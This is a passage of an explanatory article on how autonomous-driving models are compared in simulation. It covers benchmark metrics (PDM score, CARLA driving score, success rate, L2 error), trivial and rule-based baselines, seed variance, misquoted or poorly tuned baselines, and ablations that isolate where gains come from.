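# Comparing autonomous-driving models in simulation: baselines, repeated runs, variance and the meaning of reported gains

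## What is compared when one driving model is said to beat another in simulation?

A driving model is a computer system that turns sensor data, or a description of the traffic around a car, into a driving decision, a planned path or control commands such as steering and braking. Researchers mostly compare these models in simulation because testing on real roads costs a lot, puts people at risk and never repeats exactly (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*). The developers of a new model run it through a benchmark, a fixed set of driving tasks with a scoring rule, and report its score in a table alongside those of older models.

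The public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard ranks models by how they drive 220 short simulated routes. BridgeDrive scores 86.87 out of 100 and HiP-AD scores 86.77, so BridgeDrive beats HiP-AD by 0.1 points. To judge how much that difference matters, a reader has to know what kind of system each entry is, what it did in the test, and how the score was calculated from its driving.

### The models

A rule-based planner follows rules that people wrote. A common example, the Intelligent Driver Model, keeps a car on the centre line of its lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. A more elaborate planner, PDM-Closed, generates several candidate paths, simulates each for a few seconds, scores them and follows the one with the highest score. Planners like these usually need a map and the exact position of every other vehicle, which a simulator can provide. Researchers call this privileged information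 because a car with only cameras would have to work it out.

An end-to-end network learns to drive from sensor data, usually by imitating recorded drives. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that many influential systems keep structured stages, such as building a bird's-eye map of the scene. These systems are still end-to-end because training tunes all the stages toward the final driving task. UniAD, VAD and TransFuser are three end-to-end networks that often appear in comparison tables. Most such networks output a row of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds, and a separate controller converts the points into steering, throttle and brake. The score therefore depends on both the network and the controller.

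Vision-language models such as SimLingo, which builds on a language model, produce written reasoning along with their driving output. Guan and colleagues warn against crediting such a system for fluent explanations if the language doesn't improve the path it picks.

The last kind is the manoeuvre classifier, which picks one label from a short list: brake, keep speed, change lane to the left. It doesn't plan a path, so it can't drive in a simulator without extra software to carry out the chosen manoeuvre. The simplest way to score it is to count how often its label matches the recorded one.

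### Open loop, closed loop and the form in between

In an open-loop test, the model receives a moment from a recorded drive and predicts what the car should do next. A program compares the prediction with what the human driver did, but nothing acts on the prediction. These tests usually use nuScenes, a collection of real drives recorded with cameras, lidar (a laser scanner) and radar. They usually measure L2 error, the straight-line distance between a predicted position and the recorded one, so lower is better. If a model's predicted positions at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6 metres from the recorded ones, its average L2 error is 0.8 metres.

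Open-loop evaluation on recorded driving takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, but the recording doesn't change with the model's plan. If the plan drifts half a metre to the left, the next frame still shows the road from the human driver's position. Much of the recorded driving is also easy. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead.

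In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change the input it receives next. The most widely used platform is CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated towns, weather and traffic. CARLA renders the camera images, the model plans a path, the controller turns the path into steering and throttle, the simulator advances the car and everything around it by a fraction of a second, and the cycle repeats. If the car drifts half a metre, the next cycle starts from there, and the model has to recover, possibly from a position that its training data never contained. The drawbacks are the computing time required, artificial-looking images and a good deal of randomness from one run to the next.

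*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) sits between the two. It keeps real camera images but runs a short simulation instead of comparing the model's path with the human one. The model plans a four-second path from one real moment. A simulated car then follows that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the simulated car does. Some papers class NAVSIM as open loop because the model gets no further look at the scene, although its plan is driven in simulation and a nuScenes prediction is not.

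The NAVSIM score for one scene, the PDM score, multiplies two pass-or-fail checks by a weighted average:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0 if it hits another road user (0.5 for a static object). DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if not. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve, TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close in time to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A drive with no faults that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the same drive comes too close to the car in front, it scores (4 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.50. If a wheel leaves the drivable surface, it scores zero. Papers report the average over about 12,000 test scenes as a percentage. Dauner and colleagues made the test hard by removing every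 scene in which holding speed and direction already scored above 0.8.

Version 2 of NAVSIM adds a second stage, in which the model plans again from several artificial camera views. Cao and colleagues generated these views from positions near where the human driver ended up after four seconds. Views closer to where the model's first plan ended count for more. If the first plan scores 0.9 and the weighted average for the later plans is 0.7, the scene scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This tests recovery from small errors without running a full simulator. Other vehicles also react to the car in this version, but pedestrians still follow their recordings.

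### The benchmarks

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Bench2Drive the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. Bench2Drive (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) consists of 220 routes in CARLA, each roughly 150 metres long. Each route contains one of 44 traffic situations, such as a parked car pulling out, a pedestrian stepping from behind an obstacle or an unprotected left turn, and each situation appears on five routes in different towns and weather. The benchmark also includes a common training set of two million frames, because earlier teams had mostly collected their own data and nobody could tell whether a model did better because of its method or its data.

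Three other names come up often. Longest6 is an older CARLA benchmark with routes several kilometres long that tests basics such as lane following, turning and obeying traffic lights. The CARLA leaderboards are the simulator's official public contests. Each route in version 2 is 7 to 10 kilometres long and contains many difficult situations. nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), starts its simulations from recordings of 1,282 hours of real driving in four cities. It offers open-loop and closed-loop tests. In the closed-loop tests, the surrounding traffic either replays the recording or reacts to the car being tested.

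### Driving score and success rate

CARLA's driving score starts from how much of the route the car completed and shrinks that figure for every offence. For route $i$, with completion $R_i$ in percent,

$$DS_i = R_i \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the penalty factor for one type of offence and $n_j$ is how often it happened. The official factors, from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, are 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. Blocking a scenario past its time limit and failing to yield to an emergency vehicle cost 0.70 each. Driving much slower than nearby traffic can also cost a factor as low as 0.70, and CARLA checks for that after each quarter of the route.

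A car might keep up with traffic and complete 90% of its route, but hit one vehicle, run one red light and ignore one stop sign. Its penalty would be 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.336, and its driving score would be 90 × 0.336 = 30.2.

The current leaderboard has used a different formula since March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the penalty at one divided by one plus the sum of the offences' coefficients, which are now 0.70 for the vehicle collision, 0.40 for the red light and 0.25 for the stop sign. The same drive now has a penalty of 1/2.35 = 0.426 and a score of 38.3, eight points higher than before. CARLA changed the formula because competitors had learned to raise their scores by stopping early, and it recommends against comparing results across the two versions.

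Bench2Drive uses the older, multiplying formula but takes the slow-driving check out of the driving score and reports speed separately as "efficiency". Its routes are short because of the multiplication. Jia and colleagues give the example of three drives that each complete 90% of a route and run no, one or two red lights, scoring 90, 63 and 44.1. A route of several kilometres has many places where a model can make such a mistake, and a mistake at one junction lowers the score for the whole route.

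The benchmark's overall driving score is the plain average of the route scores, each of which is the route's completion multiplied by its penalty. Suppose a model completes one route with no offence (100 points) and half of another with a penalty of 0.5 (25 points). Its driving score is 62.5. Multiplying the average completion, 75, by the average penalty, 0.75, would incorrectly give 56.3. The NAVSIM score must also be calculated before averaging, and *S2Planner* (2026) explicitly warns against rebuilding it from the averaged columns of a table.

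Success rate is blunter. It is the share of routes on which the car reached its destination in time and without any offence:

$$SR = \frac{\text{routes completed without an offence}}{\text{all routes}}$$

Bench2Drive has 220 routes, so the result on one route changes the success rate by 1/220, or 0.45 percentage points. Two models with the same driving score can have very different success rates. A model that drives five of ten routes perfectly and scores 40 on the rest has a driving score of 70 and a success rate of 50%. A model that finishes all ten but runs one red light on each also has a driving score of 70, but its success rate is zero.

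### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Manoeuvre classifiers are scored from a confusion table, which counts the scenes for each combination of recorded and predicted decision. The invented table below covers 100 scenes in which the human driver either braked or kept speed.

| | Model: brake | Model: keep speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver braked** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Driver kept speed** | 4 | 76 | 80 |

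Accuracy is the share of all scenes in which the model's output matched the driver's action, here (12 + 76)/100 = 88%. For comparison, a model that never brakes would get 80% on these scenes.

The other measures look at one class at a time. For braking:

- Precision is the share of the model's brake decisions that were right: 12/(12 + 4) = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the driver's brake decisions that the model caught: 12/(12 + 8) = 0.60.
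- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60/(0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F1 by braking all the time (perfect recall, poor precision) or by braking only once, correctly (perfect precision, almost no recall). The F1 for keeping speed is 0.93 here, and the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, called macro-F1, is 0.80. The same hundred decisions can therefore be reported in an abstract as 88% accuracy, a macro-F1 of 0.80 or a braking F1 of 0.67.

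All of these are open-loop measures. They score a model's agreement with a human driver in each scene, and they count failing to brake for a child the same as failing to brake for a distant traffic queue.

### How one published number comes about

A closed-loop score is an average of route scores from one or more runs of each trained model. Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the training examples, and a number called the training seed fixes them. A new training seed gives a separately trained model, even when the code and data are identical. Each trained model then makes one or more runs through the benchmark, covering all the routes each time. An evaluation seed fixes the simulator's random choices in a run, such as the traffic, although it may not fix all of them.

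A careful team might train a model with three seeds and run each of the three resulting models three times on Bench2Drive, for nine runs and 1,980 drives over the same 220 routes. A team in a hurry might train once and run once, for 220 drives. Both would report a single score to two decimal places. A "mean of three runs" is also ambiguous, because the runs may come from one trained model or from three. Three runs of one trained model show how much the score varies between simulator runs, but not what a retrained model would have scored.

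On NAVSIM, a model that makes no random choices gets the same score every time it repeats the test, but retraining it with a different seed can still change the score. Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser with three seeds and got PDM scores of 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4.

### Where a difference between two entries can come from

One driving model may outscore another because its new architecture, training method or data source makes the car drive better, which is the explanation researchers hope for. Three other things can produce the same gap.

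The most common alternative explanation for a score gap is some other difference between the systems. In the Bench2Drive results of Jia and colleagues, a small network, TCP-traj, scores 59.90 and VAD scores 42.35, a gap of 17.6 points. The two differ in design, but TCP-traj had also learned from the internal features of an expert driver with privileged information, and VAD had not. When Jia and colleagues trained TCP-traj without those features, it scored 49.30, which removed more than half of the gap. The rest still reflects a mix of different cameras, network designs and training recipes. Comparing the two versions of TCP-traj is far more informative, because they differ in only one respect.

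A difference in scores can also come from the evaluation harness, the code that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its outputs. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaces a model's steering with steering toward the next point on the route. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76.

A small lead can also be due to chance. BridgeDrive's lead of 0.10 over HiP-AD amounts to a total of 22 points over 220 routes. Running a single red light on an otherwise perfect route lowers that route's score by 30 points, so one more such infraction by BridgeDrive would be enough to reverse the order. In the main NAVSIM comparison of Dauner and colleagues, TransFuser leads UniAD by 84.0 to 83.4, but TransFuser's own three training seeds lie 1.1 points apart.

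The choice of measure can create a gap between two models or reverse their order. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists two driving scores for the same model, Hydra-NeXt, 65.89 when slow driving is penalized and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own rules, which omit that penalty and allow more time. If the lower score were compared with a rival's score under Bench2Drive's rules, about eight points of the difference would come from the protocol. In the paper's collected results, SparseDriveV2 beats DiffRefiner on driving score, 89.15 to 87.10, but loses on success rate, 70.0% to 71.4%, a difference of about three routes.

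## Which baselines make a comparison informative?

A driving model's score means little without the scores of other systems, called baselines, on the same test. The choice of baselines determines what a comparison can show. NAVSIM is a good example because researchers have run very different systems on it. Most of the PDM scores below come from the *NAVSIM* paper, but the PDM-Closed score comes from *iPad* (2025), a paper about an end-to-end model.

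| System | What it knows | PDM score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | its own speed and direction | 20.6 |
| Ego-status network | its own speed and acceleration, plus "left", "straight" or "right" | 65.6 |
| UniAD | the same, plus cameras | 83.4 |
| TransFuser | the same, plus cameras and lidar | 84.0 |
| PDM-Closed | the true position of everything, plus a map | 89.1 |
| Human driver | | 94.8 |

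Constant velocity and a small network without cameras are trivial baselines, since neither receives any view of the road. Suppose a new model scores 75. If a paper compared it only with constant velocity, the model would look superb, and readers wouldn't learn that the small network scores 65.6 or that two existing systems score above 83.

Another reason constant velocity is a weak check on NAVSIM is that the benchmark's designers filtered out the scenes it could handle. This filtering lowered its score from 79% to 22%, while the human driver's rose from 91% to 95%. The ego-status network's score is therefore a better indication of how hard the remaining scenes are.

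PDM-Closed is a privileged baseline, and its score of 89.1 roughly indicates what a planner could achieve with perfect perception. A planner can still score higher without privileged inputs. Hydra-MDP, the winner of the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, scores 91.3 from sensor data. It learned to predict the components of the PDM score for many candidate paths and to choose among those paths.

None of these rows shows why TransFuser scores 84.0. To find out, a researcher needs a matched control, a second model that is identical except for one change. Besides planning, TransFuser learns to map its surroundings and detect other road users. Without the mapping task it scored 81.6, below all three training runs of the full model (83.3 to 84.4), so mapping probably helps. Without the detection task it scored 84.0, so detection makes no visible difference. However, each reduced version had only one training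 run.

### AD-MLP and the nuScenes planning test

The best-known case of a missing trivial baseline is planning on nuScenes. The dataset's creators deliberately proposed no planning benchmark, according to *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, an undated guide in carla_garage, a GitHub repository for CARLA driving models. Around 2022 and 2023, researchers adopted one anyway, ranking models by L2 error and by how often the planned path led to a collision.

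Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested how well a model could do on nuScenes without any view of the road. Their model, AD-MLP, is a network with two hidden layers that predicts the car's path over the next three seconds from 21 numbers: the car's positions and headings over four past frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right.

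AD-MLP had an average L2 error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, which uses six cameras, and 1.03 for UniAD. Its collision rate was 0.19%, between VAD's 0.14% and UniAD's 0.31%. The difference in collisions between AD-MLP and VAD is two or three of 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP, their own model, "an impractical toy" that could not function on a real road.

They also added the inputs one at a time. With past positions alone, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. Most cars in nuScenes keep moving as they were, so their recent motion predicts the next three seconds well. The command also contains part of the answer, because the code sets it to "left" when the human driver ends up more than two metres to the left within those three seconds.

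The comparison was also flawed because Zhai and colleagues copied the results for competing models from the VAD paper, and research groups had been calculating L2 error in different ways. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out that the code of VAD and an earlier model, ST-P3, follows a different protocol from UniAD's. UniAD's code takes the error at exactly one, two and three seconds, while the code of VAD and ST-P3 averages all errors up to each of those times.

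Suppose a path's error starts at zero and grows by 0.2 metres every half second. UniAD's method gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres, an average of 0.8. The other method gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, an average of 0.5. The second average is much lower even though the path is the same.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment more carefully. They removed the past positions from the blind network's input, since those came from the human driver's recorded path, and called the result Ego-MLP. They generated the other models' paths using the published code, slightly changed where they wanted to vary the inputs, and scored all the paths with the same program. They also added a measure of how often a path crosses the edge of the road.

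| Model | Cameras | L2 error (m) | Collisions | Road edge crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | no | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | no | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | yes | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | yes | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |

On the two customary measures, the blind network did as well as the camera models. UniAD's error was much closer to the blind network's than the copied figure of 1.03 metres suggested, partly because the versions of VAD and UniAD in this table also feed the car's speed to the planner. Without any information about the car's motion, VAD's error was 1.25 metres and UniAD's was 1.03 metres.

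Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its object detection failed completely, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46. When they kept the original images and halved the input speed, the error rose to 3.19, so VAD was planning mainly from the vehicle's own speed. Both camera models beat Ego-MLP only on the road-edge measure, which nobody had been reporting.

A network with no information about its surroundings would crash at a busy junction, so its good scores on the nuScenes planning benchmark are evidence that the benchmark measures driving ability poorly. Ideas that researchers justified with nuScenes planning results may still be sound, but those results no longer support them. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* urges researchers to stop using the benchmark and asks reviewers to reject papers that rely on it alone.

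Later benchmarks included a blind model from the start. In the first version of Bench2Drive's results, from June 2024, Jia and colleagues reported a driving score of 9.14 and a success rate of zero for AD-MLP, a blind model. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, AD-MLP completed only 1% of routes successfully but had a driving score of 29.01, while TCP, a camera model, scored 48.47. TCP looks much better than it is if its score is compared with zero, because a blind model gets more than half as many points.

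### A constant speed on Bench2Drive

Closed-loop tests need trivial baselines too. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tried one on Dev10, a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive that many teams use during development. Their baseline ignores the cameras and steers toward the next point on the route at five metres per second, without braking for anything.

The plain route-following baseline had a driving score of 48.57 on Dev10, compared with 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD. Its success rate was 20% and theirs was 30%, a difference of one route out of ten. UniAD's lead in driving score totals 48.5 points across the ten routes, less than the 100 points awarded for one perfect route. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the Dev10 driving score barely separates two of the field's most-cited models from plain route-following.

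The result covers ten routes and two models from 2023, UniAD and VAD, and it doesn't apply to systems that score in the high eighties on all 220 routes. But many papers still use these two models as their main comparison. A new model that beats them by five points on Dev10 scores only about ten points higher than a car that can't see its surroundings.

### The rule-based planner that won on nuPlan

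A baseline can be simple without being trivial. The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, is more than twenty years old and calculates only how hard to speed up or brake:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,(1 - r^{\delta} - q^{2})$$

Here $r$ is the car's speed divided by its target speed, $q$ is the desired gap to the car in front divided by the actual gap, $a$ is the maximum acceleration and $\delta$ is a constant. If $\delta = 4$ and the car is at half its target speed with twice its desired gap, the bracket is 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69, so the car accelerates at 69% of its maximum. If the gap shrinks to the desired one, the bracket becomes −0.06 and the car brakes gently.

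In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran the rule-based planner IDM on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, a set they named Val14. IDM scored 77 with reactive traffic and 76 with replayed traffic. The best learned planner in their study, PlanCNN, scored 72 and 73. Most earlier papers on learned planners had compared them only with one another, so nobody had noticed that IDM scored higher.

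They then built PDM-Closed, whose fifteen candidate paths combine five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It scored 92 and 93. A version with a small learned component won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

This was strong evidence that learned planners had not yet overtaken hand-written rules on nuPlan. It is less clear how far this result extends beyond nuPlan, because PDM-Closed has perfect knowledge of its surroundings, can't change lanes, and ranks its candidate paths with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's own score.

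The reactive traffic consists of IDM cars. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a learned traffic model that behaves more like the recorded drivers. On Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while Diffusion Planner, a learned system, rose from 68.83 to 75.70. On an ordinary random set, PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion Planner, 90.62 to 88.46. The new traffic also raised the score for replaying the human driver's own path on the random set, from 75.86 to 94.25. With the IDM cars, human driving had scored 16 points below PDM-Closed, a gap that reflects the simulated traffic more than the quality of the human's driving.

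How the hard scenarios were chosen also affects what a comparison shows. Test14-hard consists of scenarios that PDM-Closed found difficult, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that other tests of rare situations also partly measure PDM-Closed's design limits. If a learned model beats PDM-Closed only on such a set, it has shown an advantage only where PDM-Closed was already known to be weak.

*Mosaic* (2026) reports that planners combining rules with learning have taken the lead on nuPlan since 2023. Some papers exclude such planners. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), for example, leaves out those that depend heavily on rule-based corrections, in order to compare what the models have learned. This is reasonable for a paper about learning methods, but it can't support a claim that a planner drives best overall. The learned planner it builds on scores 73.87 on Val14 with reactive traffic and 75.39 with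 replayed traffic, slightly below plain IDM in both cases.

In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) removed rule-based planners' main advantage, perfect information. Look built sixteen textbook planners and gave them only what UniAD's perception detects, including its errors. Look tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed real drives. Nine of the sixteen outscored UniAD's own planner. The best scored 41.8 against UniAD's 32.0, a gain of 9.7 points with a standard error of 1.4.

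Picking the best of sixteen slightly inflates the winner's score, but not enough to explain a gain of seven standard errors. The winner may have benefited more from HUGSIM's scoring, which doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane. Look's result also covers only one end-to-end model. Still, it removes the usual excuse for omitting rule-based baselines from papers about camera-driven cars.

### Finding the cause of a gain

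Look's experiment also uses a matched control. Both planners used the same perception and passed their paths to the same controller, so any difference in driving came from the planner. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those runs, the best textbook planner finished the route, so UniAD's planner caused the collision. In 131, both planners hit a car, and the results don't show whether perception or planning was the cause.

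Adding one new part to several existing models is another way to isolate a cause. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) does this with CLAP-AD, a method for choosing the car's speed that accounts for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs. On Bench2Drive's traffic-sign routes, adding CLAP-AD raised UniAD's success rate from 14.21% to 55.26% and VAD's from 19.15% to 67.89%. Because two different models improved by similar amounts, the gain is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one of them. It also came in the situations the method was designed for.

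If a new system differs from its baseline in two ways, the comparison can't show which change caused a gain. *FlowDrive* (2025) introduces both a new planner and a new way of balancing the training data, so its comparison includes a version of Diffusion Planner retrained with the same balancing. This separates the effect of the data from that of the planner. *G2DP* (2026) uses the ordinary Diffusion Planner as a direct baseline for its own addition because the two share "a similar base generative pipeline". Similar systems can still differ in training length, data and settings, and any of those could account for part of the gain.

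### Outdated, misquoted and irreproducible baselines

Even the right baseline doesn't help if its score is wrong. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* lists several ways this happens. By design, it names no offending papers, so readers can't check how common each fault is, but similar problems appear in recent results tables.

The simplest fault is using outdated baselines. The guide describes papers at leading conferences in 2024 that claimed the best result on a benchmark even though work published years earlier had done better. Those papers compared their models only with even older ones. The guide allows an exception for rival work from roughly the previous six months, which a team may not have had time to include.

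The guide uses TransFuser as its example of a misquoted baseline. TransFuser appeared first in a conference paper and later in a journal paper with a much stronger model. Researchers often cite the journal paper but print the weaker score from the conference paper. Their own model then appears to beat the journal version, although they compared it only with the conference version.

Bench2Drive poses a similar problem because published scores for the same baseline differ. The June 2024 version of the benchmark paper gives TCP a driving score of 23.63 and TCP-traj 36.78. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) lists TCP at 40.70, and Jia and colleagues later report 59.90 for TCP-traj. A new model that scores 50 would beat TCP-traj by about 13 points or lose to it by about 10, depending on which version of the benchmark paper the baseline score came from.

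On Val14, *CaRL* (2025) reports scores of 93.87 and 93.12 for a learned planner and describes this as the first time a purely learned model beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. *Look* takes CaRL's scores from that paper but lists 91.3 and 90.6, which are below PDM-Closed's 92.8 and 92.1. The *CaRL* paper evidently contains results for more than one version of the model, so whether CaRL beats the rule-based PDM-Closed depends on which version's scores a comparison uses.

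The guide also warns against copying scores from one benchmark into a table for another. CARLA has many benchmarks with similar names, and some teams have introduced easier tests under the name of a harder one. Scores can also differ widely under the same benchmark name. On interPlan, a set of awkward situations such as jaywalking pedestrians, *FlowDrive* lists Diffusion Planner at 24.71 and *G2DP* lists it at 52.90. *FlowDrive* lists PDM-Closed at 41.23, so which planner ranks higher depends on which Diffusion Planner score is used. The papers may have used different subsets of the scenarios.

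Irreproducible results are harder to spot. On the first CARLA leaderboard, an independent server tested teams' code on secret routes, so the scores were genuine. But the server couldn't check whether a paper described the submitted system. According to the guide, later researchers ran the published code of the top three methods and got much weaker results than the leaderboard showed. Anyone who used that code as a baseline would easily beat the "state of the art", but anyone who used the leaderboard score might be comparing their model with a system that nobody had described. NAVSIM's leaderboard now requires teams to release their code and trained models, and its organisers remove entries that others can't reproduce.

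### Copying, re-running and tuning

The guide recommends rerunning baselines instead of copying their scores. This removes differences in test conditions and in the formulas, as Li and colleagues showed, but it can take a lot of computing. *NAVSIM* reports that training TransFuser took one GPU for one day, while PARA-Drive, a relative of UniAD that matched TransFuser's final score, took 80 GPUs for three days. That is 240 times as much computing to train one baseline with a single seed.

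Researchers can also run a baseline badly. Dauner and colleagues' version of a learned planner called Urban Driver scored 50 with reactive traffic and 53 with replayed traffic, while the nuPlan team's own version scored 68 and 70 in the competition. The test scenarios were different, but an early version of PDM-Hybrid scored almost the same on both sets, so Dauner and colleagues suspect that different training data and settings explain the gap. Their main finding holds, because the nuPlan team's version of IDM scored 72 and 75, ahead of both versions of Urban Driver. But a ten-point gain over their Urban Driver would probably have disappeared against the nuPlan team's version.

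Researchers can avoid the expense and possible mistakes of training a baseline by downloading the trained model its developers released and running only the test. *AdaWM* (2025) does this with the versions of UniAD and VAD that Jia and colleagues trained for Bench2Drive. The downloaded model may still differ from the published one. For example, UniAD's released version does better on nuScenes than its paper reports. Look therefore compared UniAD's score of 32.0 in the new setup with an independent team's result of 32.1 on the same scenarios. Reporting this check takes one extra line in a paper, and the check would catch most mistakes in running a baseline.

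A retrained baseline may be poorly tuned, because researchers usually spend months adjusting their own model and a few days on everyone else's. Changing a single setting can move a score by more than the gap between whole systems. In *NAVSIM*, TransFuser scored between 79.1 and 84.3 depending on its lidar range, while all four sensor-based models in the main table scored between 83.4 and 84.0. The driving score of CLAP-AD on UniAD rose from 69.53 to 74.29, without any retraining, when its developers changed how it picks among the speeds it treats as safe.

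Poor tuning could have hidden the nuPlan result. Dauner and colleagues also tried IDM with a maximum acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared instead of 1.0, and its scores fell from 77 and 76 to 54 and 66, well below PlanCNN's. If they had tested only that version, they would have concluded that learned planners beat rule-based ones.

Trying many settings also produces gains by luck. When TransFuser is retrained with different seeds, its NAVSIM score varies with a standard deviation of about 0.56 points. Suppose a team trains ten equally good versions of its model, whose scores vary by the same amount, and reports the highest test score. On average, that score will be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.9 points, above the model's true level. This is more than the gap between TransFuser and UniAD, and a baseline that the team trained only once doesn't get the same advantage.

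Equal tuning would mean giving each model the same number of attempts and choosing its settings on data outside the test. Few papers report how many attempts they made. Look describes the search for the textbook planners' settings, which used 120 nuScenes training scenes. The planners were then tested on HUGSIM without further adjustment, and UniAD was not tuned for HUGSIM either.

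## What must be the same for every model in the comparison?

TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, has a driving score of 84.21 on Bench2Drive, compared with 45.81 for UniAD. That gap is a reason to prefer TransFuser++ for anyone who needs a complete driving system, but it is much weaker evidence that TransFuser++ has the better network. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, trained it on different demonstrations from UniAD's, gave it lidar and a different controller, and averaged the predictions of three separately trained networks. Showing which component caused a gain requires keeping many more conditions equal than showing which system drives better.

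### Where CARLA's early gains came from

The best driving scores on the first CARLA leaderboard rose from below 20 to above 70 within two years. Each new method usually combined its main idea with a new training set and changes to minor parts of the system. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger tried to find out which of these had produced the gains by rebuilding TransFuser and changing it one step at a time. They trained each version with three seeds and ran each trained model three times on 16 routes in two towns excluded from the training data.

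The route signal, the input that indicates where the car should go, was one neglected detail. Older models received commands such as "turn right", while newer ones received target points, which are coordinates in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. With commands, the rebuilt TransFuser completed 56% of its routes on average and strayed from them 0.86 times per kilometre. With target points, it completed 84% and never strayed.

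To see why, Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of their lanes. TransFuser and LAV, another leading model, then planned paths straight to the nearest target point. The expert's recorded drives always pass through these points, so models easily learn to steer toward them. This brings a drifting car back to the centre of its lane, but if the next point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner into the opposing lane and can crash.

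LAV's developers credited a refinement module with raising route completion by about 50 points. That module was also the only part of LAV that received the target point, so Jaeger and colleagues suspect most of the improvement in steering came from the target point.

A second hidden influence was the form of the output. Many models predict waypoints, the car's positions at fixed times, so the spacing of the points also sets the speed. Waypoints 4 metres and half a second apart mean 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h. The expert in the training data aimed for one of four speeds: 0, 7, 18 or 29 km/h. TransFuser's waypoints produced every speed in between, because a network that outputs only one set of points tends to average the possibilities when the scene is uncertain. The car therefore slows down whenever the prediction is uncertain, which happens to prevent collisions.

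Jaeger and colleagues replaced the waypoints with a path and a separate choice among the expert's speeds. If the network gives 29 km/h a probability of 60% and stopping 40%, the car can drive at the likelier speed, 29 km/h, or at the probability-weighted average, 17 km/h. When the car always took the likeliest speed, collisions with vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre and the driving score fell from 49 to 40. Using the weighted average raised the score to 50. A paper that introduced a new network and also switched to the likeliest speed could have lost nine points for a reason unrelated to the network.

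Together, the changes raised the driving score from 39 to 60:

| Change | Driving score after it |
|---|---|
| TransFuser with target points | 39 |
| A decoder that keeps the layout of the scene | 43 |
| Extra training images from a shifted and rotated camera | 49 |
| Path and weighted speed instead of waypoints | 50 |
| Separate perception training first, doubling the training time | 54 |
| Three times as much training data | 60 |

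The last two steps added 10 of the 21 points without any new component in the network. The size of each step is approximate because scores varied between training seeds, with a standard deviation of 1 to 9 points.

The finished model, TransFuser++, scored 69 on Longest6, 11 points above the best earlier models. It had no new central idea. An earlier model, Interfuser, already had a similar decoder and predicted a path, but its developers had treated both as minor. Interfuser scored 47, although it used four cameras to TransFuser++'s one and about four times as much data. The 11-point gain is good evidence that TransFuser++ was the better system on Longest6, but the evidence for its individual parts comes from the step-by-step experiments.

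### Training data and the expert behind it

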